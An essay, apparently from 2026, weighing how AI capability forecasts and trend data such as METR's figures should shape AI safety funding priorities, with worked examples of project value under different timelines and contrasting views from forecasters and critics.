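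The forecasting group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. All of these dates favour A. But several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic reported about itself, so their agreement adds less support than agreement among the same number of independent methods would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a record of expecting too little progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a hard coding benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than forecast. However, one reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

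An error of five years is too small to change the panel's choice, which would change only if the median fell from 2050 to about 2030. The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, 20 years before AGI. If that milestone came three years early and the gap stayed the same, AGI would move only to 2047. Better measurements of software tasks can't show whether the gap is really 20 years.

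### What timing leaves out

The example starts with benefits of 1 and 3 units, but no trend figure can supply those numbers. A funder might estimate the benefit of a project as:

size of the harm × share the project would prevent × chance that it works × chance that nobody else would have done it

Suppose B addresses a harm of 100 units and would prevent 10% of it if it works. B has a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of doing something that nobody else would have done, so its expected value is 3 units. If another group is planning similar work and the 50% falls to 25%, B is worth 1.5 units and the break-even wait rises from 3.2 to 8.5 years. A few phone calls to other funders about their plans could affect the decision more than a year spent improving the trend data.

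Capability figures help estimate the size of a harm, but they aren't enough. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether a new capability changes an existing risk, for instance by helping attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws twice as fast could make computer systems safer or less safe, depending on who uses it first and how quickly their owners fix the flaws.

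A forecast is also more useful if it shows what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would alter that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts. The November forecast gives a date assuming nobody slows down. A second date, assuming governments adopt a particular limit, would help a funder judge how much time a campaign for that limit might gain.

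They also propose agreeing in advance on triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Whether that trigger has been met depends on the meaning of "substantially". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures, according to which Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, which is below the threshold. But AI did at least large chunks of the work under close human direction in more than 90% of it. A funder who adopts such a trigger should settle the definition before seeing the data.

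Some priorities do not depend on a forecast date. Sarma and colleagues suggest adjusting workforce policy in response to observed changes in jobs and productivity, and continuing to invest in innovation whatever one believes about AI timelines.

### Whether trends should steer priorities

The case for using trends to set priorities is that work can finish too late to help. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He argues that people in AI safety should choose work that could pause AI development or slow it greatly within 6 to 12 months. With a median wait of 1.2 years, a six-month project would keep about 75% of its value, a one-year project 56% and a six-year project 3%.

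Jurkovic's conclusion about speed follows easily from his forecast, but the work he recommends does not. He favours lobbying AI companies and the California state government. He would also lobby Congress or the president if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. METR's data on Anthropic can't be used to predict whether any of these campaigns would succeed, because that is a political question.

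O'Donovan and colleagues, who wrote the London survey, object to basing the agenda on forecasts of AI capabilities. They would rather start from the harms that already worry the public. Like Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, they describe AI as a "normal" technology. They also argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate, and that readers should be sceptical of risk assessments by people with political or financial stakes.

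O'Donovan and his co-authors compare surveys in which AI researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Their own survey dates from summer 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving now. But their main complaint is about which harms receive attention, and it still applies if progress is faster.

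The two-project formula shows why the sides can misunderstand each other. Suppose project C reduces a harm that AI is already causing and, like A, finishes in one year. The factor 2^(−1/m) appears in the values of both projects and cancels out, so the choice between them depends entirely on their payoffs and no forecast can change it. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 and people who care most about present harms might both reject a six-year assessment, then disagree completely about what to fund instead.

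Trend data are still useful for work on some present harms. Someone working on cybercrime needs to know how quickly AI is improving at finding software flaws, and someone working on disinformation may want to know how persuasive it has become. The misuse of personal data depends more on how companies behave, so a capability index helps little there. The London team is right that such an index gives no reason to put cybercrime ahead of privacy, but a funder who ignored capability trends altogether could prepare for outdated kinds of cyberattack.

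Experts disagree widely about how large AI's effects will be. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to electricity's, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance that it will match the rise of humans. A funder who gives most weight to the first possibility could reasonably concentrate on familiar social harms, while one who takes the last seriously may decide that an 11% chance of such a large change matters more, if there is something useful to fund.

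### Changes of priority on record

Forecasts changed within days of METR's report. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) published an article on the report on 12 November, and another on 30 November urging readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. But on 22 October, before the report came out, it had already told staff at AI companies to reassess their projects and move immediately if other work could do more to delay or manage AI that improves itself. METR's figure therefore can't have been the only reason for the greater urgency.

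People seem to have changed their work more slowly. Jurkovic wrote on 13 November that most people in non-technical AI safety jobs weren't pursuing plans likely to succeed within a year. This is one person's impression, and eight days is very little time to change jobs or redirect a grant.

OpenAI has documented a larger change in what its researchers do. The work it recorded on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because it hired new staff and partly because existing researchers moved to these subjects. Growth picked up considerably after the company responded to the Hugging Face attack in July, which suggests that a failure had more influence than a trend figure. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

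Trend figures have also made measurement a higher priority. Jurkovic recommends that outside researchers assess AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power, because a pause would need this information. Pistillo and his colleagues at Apollo Research, including the Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, cite the rise in the share of work led by Claude from under 1% to 26% to argue for a government reporting standard. They also argue that handing research to AI agents is already dangerous, even if it never leads to explosive self-improvement, so their proposal would still make sense if the forecasts for 2027 proved wrong.

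A company can also write a trend into its rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet this definition. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying that, from her reading of METR's report, Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold. A modest difference in the estimated speed-up could decide whether the rule applies, so the measurement matters even to people who agree about the risk.

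Grantmakers also have to consider the opposite possibility, that progress or investment collapses. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and guessed that the true figure was higher. Chen and another commenter thought a crash would probably make self-improving AI less imminent. A six-year project would then be more likely to finish in time, but donors whose wealth depends on AI shares would have less money to fund it.
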